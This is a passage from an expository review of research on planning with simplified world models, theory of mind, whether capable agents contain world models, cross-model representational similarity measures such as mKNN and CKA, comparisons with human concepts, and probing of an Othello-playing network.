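where V*(s) is the value of the best plan from s and V^φ(s) is the value of the plan from the simplified problem. Merging changes each action value by at most ε/(1 − γ) once the errors of all future steps are added up. The planner might overrate one action by this much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so a single wrong choice costs up to twice as much. It could make a wrong choice at every step, which brings in another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

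With γ = 0.95, no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ) = 20. The limit on the loss is 0.8 when ε is 0.001, 8 when ε is 0.01, and 20 when ε is 0.025, at which point it guarantees nothing. The corresponding limit for states with similar rewards and transitions is far weaker. For 100 states it is about 1.5 million times ε, so it guarantees nothing unless ε is below about 0.000013.

These are worst cases. In one test, a taxi had to collect passengers from a grid and deliver them, and merging states with ε as high as 0.025 did not reduce performance. Above that, performance fell sharply, which Abel and colleagues attribute to losing information that the taxi needed to finish the job. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, no two states had exactly the same action values, so exact merging removed no states. The researchers also had to solve each problem in full before they could simplify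 it. The theory identifies good simplifications but gives no efficient way to find them, so a planner saves effort only if it can reuse a simplification or find one without solving the full problem.

### How people simplify a maze

People appear to make simplified models as they need them. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) had people steer a dot through 12 mazes on an 11-by-11 grid, and analysed data from 161 participants. Each maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven blue obstacles, all in plain view. After each maze, participants rated on an eight-point scale how aware they had been of each obstacle.

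The researchers compared the ratings with a formula. Let c be the set of obstacles that a person takes into account, and let π_c be the best plan if no other obstacles existed. The value of representing the maze in this way is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where U(π_c) is how well the plan works in the real maze, with every obstacle in place, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the set. Each step costs one point, so an obstacle is worth including only if knowing about it saves more than one step on average. If ignoring an obstacle would add four steps to the route, including it raises the value by three. If the route would be the same either way, including it lowers the value by one.

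For each maze, the researchers calculated the value of all 128 possible sets of obstacles. They assumed that people choose a set with probability proportional to exp(10 · VOR), which strongly favors the best sets. For each obstacle, they then added up the probabilities of the sets that contained it. Participants generally reported more awareness of the obstacles with high totals. A later version of the theory, in which people can change the set as they plan, accounted for 53% of the variation in average awareness between obstacles. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the model's noise settings to maximise it.

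To test whether people simply remembered the obstacles they passed, the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but crucial to choosing it. Afterwards, 78 participants saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. One control group looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing a task that needed no planning. Another followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. After adjusting for the control groups' answers, the coefficient linking the theory's predictions to accuracy fell only from 0.65 to 0.58, while the coefficient for confidence fell from 0.104 to 0.039. Looking at the maze and moving through it therefore explain much of the link with confidence but little of the link with accuracy.

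In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them. The theory also predicted which obstacles people uncovered and how long they looked at them. This is better evidence about planning because it doesn't depend on memory.

Calculating the predictions took 128 plans for each maze, although one plan with all seven obstacles would have solved it. Ho and colleagues don't suggest that people do this, and they leave open how people find a good simplification. The mazes also came already divided into obstacles, whereas the manager has no list of facts about the engineer from which to pick the two or three that matter. Still, the experiments suggest that a planner's knowledge can be large and detailed, as long as the planner can quickly extract a small model for the task.

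### Changing what somebody does

Planning how to influence a person requires a theory of mind, a causal model of how perceptions, beliefs and desires produce people's actions and feelings. Ho, Saxe and Cushman explain why with an example. Harold wants lunch from a food truck. He saw it this morning in the north parking lot, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north even if she doesn't consider his beliefs. She may have learned from experience that he goes wherever he last saw the truck.

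Now suppose Grace wants Harold to find the truck. He uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot, so his using that door predicts very well that he will go south. But if Grace urges him to use it today, he will walk out of the south door and turn north. His belief about the truck determines both which door he chooses and where he goes, so Grace must change that belief, for example by telling him to look out of the south window.

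A good plan may also rely on a sequence of events that has never happened before. Grace wants to hide the truck's location from their officemate Luke. She could falsely announce that somebody is giving away T-shirts in the south lot. Harold and Luke would both believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he would go there and find the truck. A statistical model of Harold's lunches would be unlikely to produce this plan, because talk of T-shirts doesn't normally lead people to Lebanese food.

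Habit is another alternative to theory of mind that takes little computation. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she may come to use it more often around him without thinking about why it works. Habits involve no search, so they suit situations that recur. However, they don't predict what will happen, and they persist even when the person no longer wants the result. With statistical prediction, Grace knows what to expect but not what to do. Ho, Saxe and Cushman think people use habit and statistical prediction for much of daily life and turn to theory of mind when the situation or the goal is new.

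They argue that planning also requires this causal model to be abstract and structured. "Harold wants Lebanese food" is abstract because it leaves out which dish he wants and how badly. Telling him that the food is poisoned and filling him up with pizza then both count as ways to remove that desire. The model is structured because its parts, such as beliefs and desires, keep their causal roles in new combinations. Grace can therefore choose which belief or desire to change before she considers how to change it. With 20 beliefs and desires to choose from and 50 ways to change each, she would compare 70 options instead of 1,000.

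Even so, the list of options is long. Grace could send an email, show Harold a photograph or bring his grandmother to the south lot. People probably shorten the search by starting with options that have often been useful and discarding those the situation rules out. Telling Harold the truth comes to mind quickly, and Grace rejects it because Luke would hear.

The argument for structure and abstraction is mainly about what planning requires. Much of the supporting evidence comes from physical tasks and from game-playing programs such as MuZero, which learns a simplified model of a game together with the planner that uses it. Experiments on influencing other people have mostly given participants a narrow choice of actions, so they hardly test the search for a good action. It is also hard to tell whether someone who successfully influences another person used a theory of mind or a well-practised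 habit.

### Whether a capable agent must have a model

A system might learn enough habits to do without a model, though whether it would still contain one depends on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for everything from video generators to simulators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model more narrowly, as an estimate, with a known limit on its error, of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

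They prove that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent goals and watch what it does can recover such a model. Suppose a lever opens a gate 30% of the time. We ask the agent to press a red or blue button and then pull the lever 20 times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the gate opens at most k times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the gate opens more than k times. When k is 5, the best agent presses blue, which has a 58% chance of success. When k is 6, it presses red, which has a 61% chance. From the switch at 6 out of 20, we can infer that the gate opens about 30% of the time.

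Real agents make mistakes. Suppose the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, for every goal made of up to n sub-goals in sequence. The error in the recovered model is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability. With n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.053 for an event with a 50% chance. For an event with a 1% chance, the limit is 0.0105, which is larger than the chance itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. This is a serious gap for planning, because a planner may be looking for just such a rare outcome.

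The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities don't change. It doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can achieve its goals perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. They also tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about competence, but the recovered model's average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

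*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. Surprisingly, the extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the real states and have no deadline. After its first choice, the agent can succeed by wandering at random, so it only needs to know which option is more likely. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

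Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it. An agent that looked up the right action for every goal in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem without planning. The recovered model needn't be compact either. For 20 states and five actions it has 2,000 entries, and the number of entries grows with the square of the number of states. The model gives the effects of actions but may not show how things that change at the same moment affect each other. The theorem also assumes that the set of states is given, but nobody has a list of the states an engineer can be in.

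### Recovering the variables of the world

A learner that starts from images or text has to find the relevant variables first. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove when one training method, LeJEPA, does this. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, trains a network to give similar representations to related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video, without reproducing the pixels. Giving every observation the same representation would satisfy this goal, so LeJEPA also requires the representations to follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution.

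Suppose the world has N independent variables z, each with a normal distribution, and they change according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar z′ is to z. The network sees only g(z), where g is an unknown function that may scramble the variables thoroughly. Write h(z) for the network's representation of g(z). If h(z) has the required Gaussian distribution and the average squared distance between h(z′) and h(z) is as small as possible, then h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

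The proof splits each output of the network into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between one observation and the next, the part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic part and 0.73 for the cubic part. Any curvature in the representation therefore makes related observations less similar, and training penalises it. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds in which independent variables change with added noise, only Gaussian ones give this guarantee.

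The result comes closer to a convergence theorem than the work on natural latents does, because it concerns an actual training objective. Any two LeJEPA networks that reach the optimum in such a world will have the same representation apart from a rotation or reflection. The theorem doesn't show that training will reach the optimum, but in simulations with up to 2,048 variables, the networks' outputs explained more than 99.9% of the variation in the true variables.

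Planning in the rotated representation gives the same plan as planning with the true variables if the rotation leaves the objective unchanged. Minimizing distance to a target is one such objective, since rotating a map doesn't change which route is shortest. But a goal that concerns one variable, such as keeping an elbow straight, requires knowing which direction in the representation corresponds to the elbow. *DSReg* (2026) is designed to recover each variable separately, up to order and sign. In either case, the planner still has to learn what its actions do.

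The researchers also trained LeJEPA on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, the representation and the angles each explained up to 95% of the variation in the other. When they used recordings of the arm carrying out a task, the angles never explained more than 50% of the variation in the representation. Depending on the time between frames, the representation explained at best about 80% of the variation in both angles, and at worst almost none of the variation in one of them. Plans made with the representation were also worse. When the arm moves purposefully, it is in some positions far more often than others, and several of the theorem's assumptions fail. Text written by people also records mostly purposeful behaviour, but a two-jointed arm is only weak evidence about how much this matters.

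The theorem doesn't guarantee a small representation, because the network has as many outputs as the world has variables. When Klindt and colleagues gave a network fewer than eight outputs for a world with eight variables, it kept some of the variables (or combinations of them) nearly intact and lost the rest. Which ones a network keeps is an open question, and the training objective gives no reason to expect it to keep the ones a planner needs.

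### A door code and a gas

Information can be very useful for planning without being a natural latent. Suppose you are locked out of a building, and the door has a four-digit code that exists only in the lock. The code determines your plan completely. If you know it, you can get in within five seconds, whereas trying the 10,000 possibilities at the same speed takes about seven hours on average. But the code isn't a natural latent, because no other part of the building contains any information about it. A learner that kept only facts it could recover from several places would discard it.

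Suppose you want to move one particular molecule of a gas through a tiny shutter between two containers. The temperature is very nearly a natural latent, and you can measure it almost anywhere in the gas. You can use it to work out how fast molecules typically move, and so estimate how long you might have to wait. But you can't use it to decide when to open the shutter for this molecule, which changes direction billions of times a second. The temperature would be the right thing to measure if you wanted to warm the room instead.

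Facts about a person can be of either kind. The engineer's impatience may show in every email he writes. But if he has secretly accepted a job elsewhere, that may affect how he takes the news about his project more than the wording does, even though he hasn't mentioned it in any email.

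## Measurements of how far representations match between models and with people

Two networks trained on the engineer's emails might keep the same facts about him or different ones, and researchers can check this kind of thing by comparing the networks' internal activity. They usually give both networks the same inputs and compare which inputs each network represents similarly. They can't compare the activity number by number, because one network may use 768 numbers for each input and another 4,096, and the twelfth number need not mean the same thing in both.

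### Two measures of similarity

Suppose two networks each represent six things by a single number.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 10 |
| Dog | 1 | 11 |
| Car | 10 | 0 |
| Van | 11 | 1 |
| Apple | 20 | 20 |
| Pear | 21 | 21 |

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN, is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

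where n is the number of inputs and N_A(i) is the set of k inputs closest to input i in network A. With k = 1, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in both networks, the car's is the van and the apple's is the pear, so the score is 1. With k = 2 it falls to 0.5, because the second neighbours all differ. The cat's second neighbour, for instance, is the car in network A and the van in network B. Unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.4 for k = 2.

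Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also takes account of how similar the inputs are. First subtract each network's average representation. Then let Kᵢⱼ be the inner product of network A's representations of inputs i and j (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results), and let Lᵢⱼ be the same for network B. The score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. When each representation is a single number, CKA is just the square of the correlation between the two columns. Here the correlation is 201.5/401.5, or 0.50, so CKA is 0.25. The networks pair up the same things but arrange the pairs differently, and only CKA registers the difference when k = 1.

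Rotating a representation, or stretching it equally in every direction, changes neither score, so two LeJEPA networks whose representations differed only by a rotation would match perfectly.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In the best-known use of these measures, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different designs, training objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world". The proposal is close to the convergence claim of the natural abstraction hypothesis, although the main experiment did not test whether the shared representation is small.

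Huh and colleagues gave vision networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each pairing of a vision network with a language model, they calculated mKNN with k = 10 for every combination of layers and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores. This trend was very weak when they used CKA.

The scores were low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 for one typical pairing, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance is about 0.01, so the match is real but far from complete. Some of the vision networks, such as the CLIP networks, were also not independent of language, because they had learned from pictures paired with captions. The DINOv2 and MAE networks are better evidence because they had learned from pictures alone.

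Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, lists three reasons Huh and colleagues gave for why networks would converge: few representations are good for many tasks at once, large networks can express more of the possible solutions and so are more likely to have one in common, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Cifuentes also proves that two models of an environment can make the same predictions without their hidden states corresponding even roughly. The hidden states do correspond for some restricted kinds of model, such as linear models that are as small as possible.

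### Corrections for width and depth

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger networks can score higher even when their representations have nothing to do with each other. One cause is width. If we pair each picture with a random caption, the average CKA is

√(d_A · d_B) / (n − 1),

where d_A and d_B are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two representations use. With 1,024 inputs and effective dimensions of 100 and 400, unrelated networks would score about 0.20. For mKNN the chance level stays at about 0.01, however wide the networks are.

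Depth is the other cause. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 24-layer one involves 288 pairs of layers, and doubling both depths raises this to 1,152. The best of 1,152 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 288.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They took as a threshold τ the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded, and rescaled the real score s to

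(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or to zero if s was below τ. Across 204 pairings of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no match after the correction. Gröger and colleagues concluded that capable networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They found the same pattern with video.

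Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the correction could itself remove a real trend. Suppose a small language model has a best CKA score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.10, which gives a corrected score of 0.44. A larger model has a best score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.25, which gives 0.40. After correction, the larger model appears to match less well. But its threshold may come from a layer with a very high chance score, while its best real match is in a different layer with a low chance score.

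Shi and colleagues checked this in four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA score with the vision networks.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that it is still unclear whether networks converge in their overall arrangement of inputs.

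These samples are small. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, and three scores would increase with size by chance one time in six. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values before comparing networks. Removing this step changed the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. This seems more worrying than the dispute over thresholds, because it affects mKNN, the neighbour measure that both sides had treated as reliable.

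In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the overall arrangement without using distances. They compared the networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that joins all the inputs with the least total length. The two networks in the example above share three of their five links. More capable models shared more links, even after correction, but the trend flattened as the lengths of the links were required to match more closely. They took this as evidence of global convergence. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, as all three do in the example. The trees therefore add little to what mKNN with k = 1 had already measured.

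### Coarse and fine agreement

An input's nearest neighbours depend on how many candidates are searched. Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. In a collection of 15 million, the overlap between the vision network and the language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they compared 10 neighbours per item, and from 0.058 to 0.001 when they compared one. The overlap between pairs of vision networks and between pairs of language models fell much less.

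In a small collection of captioned pictures, the nearest neighbour to a photograph of a car, or to its caption, may be any other vehicle. The two networks then match because the collection contains nothing closer. In a large collection, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both neighbours are sensible, but they are different items, so the networks don't match.

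An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, so the networks have something in common. When Koepke and colleagues let k grow with the collection, always taking the nearest 1% (10,000 neighbours in a collection of a million), the overlap stayed about the same. Better language models and richer captions did not produce close agreement on finer detail. Even in the original test, the improvement with stronger language models levelled off for recent ones.

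Shi and colleagues mostly agree, adding that a larger collection with the same k is a stricter test, so a falling score does not contradict the earlier one. They measured how fast the overlap falls as the collection grows from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Each doubling multiplied the overlap between vision and language models by about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for chance. The factor was about 0.86 for two different vision networks and about 0.99 for two copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. So the fine detail of a representation seems to depend on the kind of data and the design of the network, and hardly at all on random variation between training runs.

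Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why networks might agree on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They propose that each thing has a few attributes out of a very large number, and that a network represents it by adding up one pattern for each attribute. A lemon and a banana share the attributes "yellow" and "fruit", so they will be fairly close in any good network. How close they are depends on the weight the network gives to colour, which can vary with its training.

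To test this, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few patterns from a large set. The rewritten versions often matched better between vision and language models than the originals did. Common words also matched better than rare ones. The mismatch was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have about half the mismatch. If this account is right, networks share a set of fairly discrete concepts, as the convergence claim requires, but they share the rarer ones less reliably.

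The natural abstraction hypothesis mainly requires coarse agreement, since it is about categories such as cars rather than individual photographs of them. Planning may require finer agreement. Two language models might both separate apologies from complaints, but a manager who has already decided to apologise has to choose between apologies. In the tests with pictures and captions, the representations match least on distinctions within a category.

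### Agreement from shared design and shared data

Networks' representations can also match without the networks having learned anything. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models of the same designs, with random weights. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435. An untrained network still tends to turn similar texts into similar activity, which probably accounts for much of this similarity.

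Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found an even larger gap between CKA scores before and after training. The score between two small language models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, was about 0.81 before training and 0.014 after, while mKNN rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit suspects that a few very large values in the trained networks dominate the CKA calculation. That would not explain why Usama and Chang also found higher scores before training when they compared neighbours. The difference may be due to the models or the inputs, which were whole questions in one study and pairs of concepts in the other. A high score between trained networks is weak evidence of shared learning unless we know the score for untrained networks of the same design.

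Shared data is harder to rule out. Most large models learn from overlapping collections of text and photographs, and people chose what to write about and what to photograph. Two models could therefore converge on the habits of writers and photographers without converging on anything that a very different learner would find. Using a vision network trained without captions reduces this problem, but people still took the photographs it was trained on.

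Cárdenas Piepereit's results give some reason to take the problem seriously. Words that tend to occur together had reliably similar representations at every tested layer in two of the four models, while synonyms that look nothing alike did in only one. If the models organised words by meaning, we would expect the synonyms to have similar representations at least as reliably.

Usama and Chang also found that models' representations are more alike on questions the models get wrong. CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most four of the 14 models answered correctly, and 0.830 on questions that at least ten answered correctly. The gap was about the same when they added two models with 70 billion parameters or more. In mathematics, however, CKA was lower on hard questions (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic but many ways to reach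 a correct answer about science. These are raw scores on groups of about 200 questions, so the width of the networks has probably inflated them. The differences between scores are more reliable than the scores themselves because the groups were similar in size. These differences count against the idea that models become alike simply by representing the world correctly.

### Whether one network can use another's representation

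A similarity score does not show what a representation is for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old problem from the philosophy of mind. If a pattern of activity occurs whenever an animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light, the correlation alone can't settle whether the pattern represents only dogs or both dogs and badly lit horses. They argue that what the pattern represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Two networks could have the same pattern and use it differently.

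Usama and Chang looked for such differences by dividing each model's layers into two groups. They split them at the first layer where a probe (a small model that reads a quantity out of the activity) could predict better than chance whether the final answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this as the models agreeing about the question but reasoning about it differently. They may be right, but the later layers also prepare the next word from each model's own vocabulary, so they could differ even if the reasoning were the same.

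A probe trained on one model could also predict whether a different model would answer correctly, but with only 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant information from a model changed 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers, depending on the test. So the models shared some information about whether they were right, but it had little effect on their answers.

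A stronger test is to connect part of one network to part of another. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that predict how a simulated scene will change after an action. Each model learned a six-layer predictor on top of a pretrained vision network that stayed fixed. During training, predictors built on the vision networks SigLIP and MAE became more similar to a reference model built on DINOv2, as measured by mKNN, but one built on ResNet, an older design, did not. The ResNet model also planned worst in four of the five tasks, so it is unclear whether its design or its poor learning kept it from becoming more similar.

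Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters to translate between the two parts. A planner used the combined model to choose its actions. The table gives the success rates in two navigation tasks.

| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | DINOv2 (original model) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
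| SigLIP | SigLIP (original model) | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| MAE | MAE (original model) | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

This is the most direct evidence so far that separately trained models can share something a planner can use. In the maze, every combination worked at least 72% of the time. The adapters may have contributed to this success, since they were small trained networks.

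In the wall task, the failures came from joining MAE's early layers to other models' later layers. MAE's own later layers succeeded more than half the time using the same early layers. Those early layers must therefore have contained much of the needed information, in a form that the other models' later layers could not use even with an adapter. Growing similarity to the reference model did not prevent this. Li and colleagues instead attribute the failures to MAE being a weaker planner, and argue that an adapter can't supply missing information.

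Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to convert one language model's activity while processing a question into another model's activity for the same question. For 20 new questions, the converted activity was closest to the second model's activity for the same question 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The method worked for three pairings of models that process text in only one direction, but failed for FLAN-T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions.

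The next test inserted the converted activity into the second model while it was writing, to see whether the text would reflect the original question. In one pairing, it did so in 7 of 30 attempts, compared with none when the inserted activity came from a different question. It never did so in the other two pairings, which both had Mistral-7B as the second model, although the conversion had worked just as well. Even the successful attempts matched the original question only loosely. For example, after receiving the activity for a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle, the model wrote about the number of legs on animals. This fits the evidence that models share coarse structure more than detail.

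### Comparisons with people

Testing the human-compatibility claim requires comparing what models have learned with the concepts people use. A common test is to show someone three objects and ask which is least like the other two. The third object changes what counts as similar. As *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains, people may put tomato and milk together if the third object is a table, since both are food. If the third object is wine, they may put milk with the wine instead.

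The largest collection of such judgements, THINGS, covers 1,854 objects. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports that it contains 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people. About 1.06 billion sets of three objects are possible, so the collection includes fewer than one in 200 of them.

Researchers can summarise the judgements by giving each object a score of zero or more on each of a number of dimensions. The similarity of two objects is the inner product of their scores, and the probability that people pick object c as the odd one out is

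exp(a · b) / [exp(a · b) + exp(a · c) + exp(b · c)],

where a, b and c are the objects' lists of scores. Suppose the only dimensions are food and drink. Tomato scores (2, 0), milk and wine both score (1, 2), and table scores (0, 0). Then table is the odd one out with a probability of 79% when it appears with tomato and milk. Replace the table with wine, and tomato becomes the odd one out with a probability of 91%.

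*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes results from Du and colleagues, who fitted scores of this kind to people's choices and, separately, to choices made by ChatGPT-3.5 and by Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. In each case 66 dimensions were enough, and many were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". The models' dimensions closely matched the human ones. They also matched activity in human brain regions that respond especially to faces and places, although broad categories alone might produce that match.

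This is good evidence that people's similarity judgements have a compact summary. With 66 scores for each of 1,854 objects, about 122,000 numbers can be used to predict a billion possible choices. But the summary predicts only one kind of judgement. For example, it can predict that people will group milk with wine, but not what happens if someone spills either.

Disagreements between people limit how high a model can score. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates that limit at about 68%, where guessing would give 33%. The concepts extracted from language models predicted people's choices less accurately than that. The comparison was a little unfair to the models, since the people had seen photographs and the models had worked from words.

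A model could match people on one task without having a single underlying concept that it uses for every task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared people with GPT-3 on several tasks, including listing an object's features, choosing the odd one out and rating pairs for similarity. The similarities implied by GPT-3's odd-one-out choices accounted for 82% of the variance in those implied by people's feature lists. But the similarities from another of GPT-3's tasks accounted for less than half of the variance in those implied by its own feature lists and odd-one-out choices, whereas people's answers had much the same structure in every task. GPT-3 is many generations old, and current models may be more consistent.

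People and models might also share a concept but keep different amounts of detail. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) describes a trade-off between compression and meaning. Someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near a playground may remember only a big scary dog near some children. That is enough to decide whether to take the children home, but not to find the dog's owner. The researchers measure the trade-off with statistics on how models and people group words. They caution that these statistics are a proxy and do not cover everything people do with concepts.

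These language models all learned from text that people wrote, so we would expect some match with human concepts even if the world had no natural categories. The match supports the practical side of human-compatibility, because current models often group objects as people do. It is much weaker evidence that a learner without human text would do the same. THINGS also includes only objects that can be photographed, so it leaves out the moods and motives that a manager would need to plan around, such as an engineer's impatience.

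## Studies of what networks store and use: games, maps and text

A language model could represent the engineer's impatience clearly without ever using it to choose a word. This is hard to check for moods because nobody can look up how impatient he really was. Researchers have therefore studied networks trained on board games, street maps and simulated planets, where they know the true state and rules. They can then run four tests, and a network can pass any one of them and fail the next: whether they can read a fact from the network's activity, whether changing that activity changes what the network does, whether the facts fit together into one consistent model, and whether the network uses that model to look ahead.

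### Reading a board from a list of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares such as C5. The network never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that open with C5 (a quarter of all possible games) predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

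To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict the state of a square from numbers inside the network. They fed the network the first part of many games and saved the 512 numbers that it computed at a given layer after the last move. They labelled each list of numbers with the true state of a particular square (black, white or empty), trained a probe on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. They repeated the procedure on an untrained network to see how well a probe could do when the network had learned nothing.

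The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. Linear probes on the trained network were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time at its best, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe also works, with up to 99.6% accuracy, if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. Suppose one of the network's numbers is +1 when a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. For a black disc that stays where it is, this number changes sign every turn,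 so multiplying it by a fixed weight can't identify the disc as black. The network had a simple representation of the board, but the first researchers had described the board differently. The same could easily happen with concepts about people, where there is no rulebook to suggest better labels.

### Changing the board

A probe may find information that the network never uses, so researchers also intervene on the network's activity. Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activity so that the probe's output for that square switched to the opposite colour. Changing a single layer is unlikely to be enough, because later layers also draw on activity that still reflects the original board, so they repeated the adjustment at every layer from partway through the network to the last. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted both the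 illegal moves included and the legal moves missing as errors. Judged against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the adjustments and 0.12 with them. Nanda and colleagues reduced the average to 0.10 just by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activity.

The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, where it reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. Such boards can't have appeared in training, so the network must compute the legal moves from the squares.

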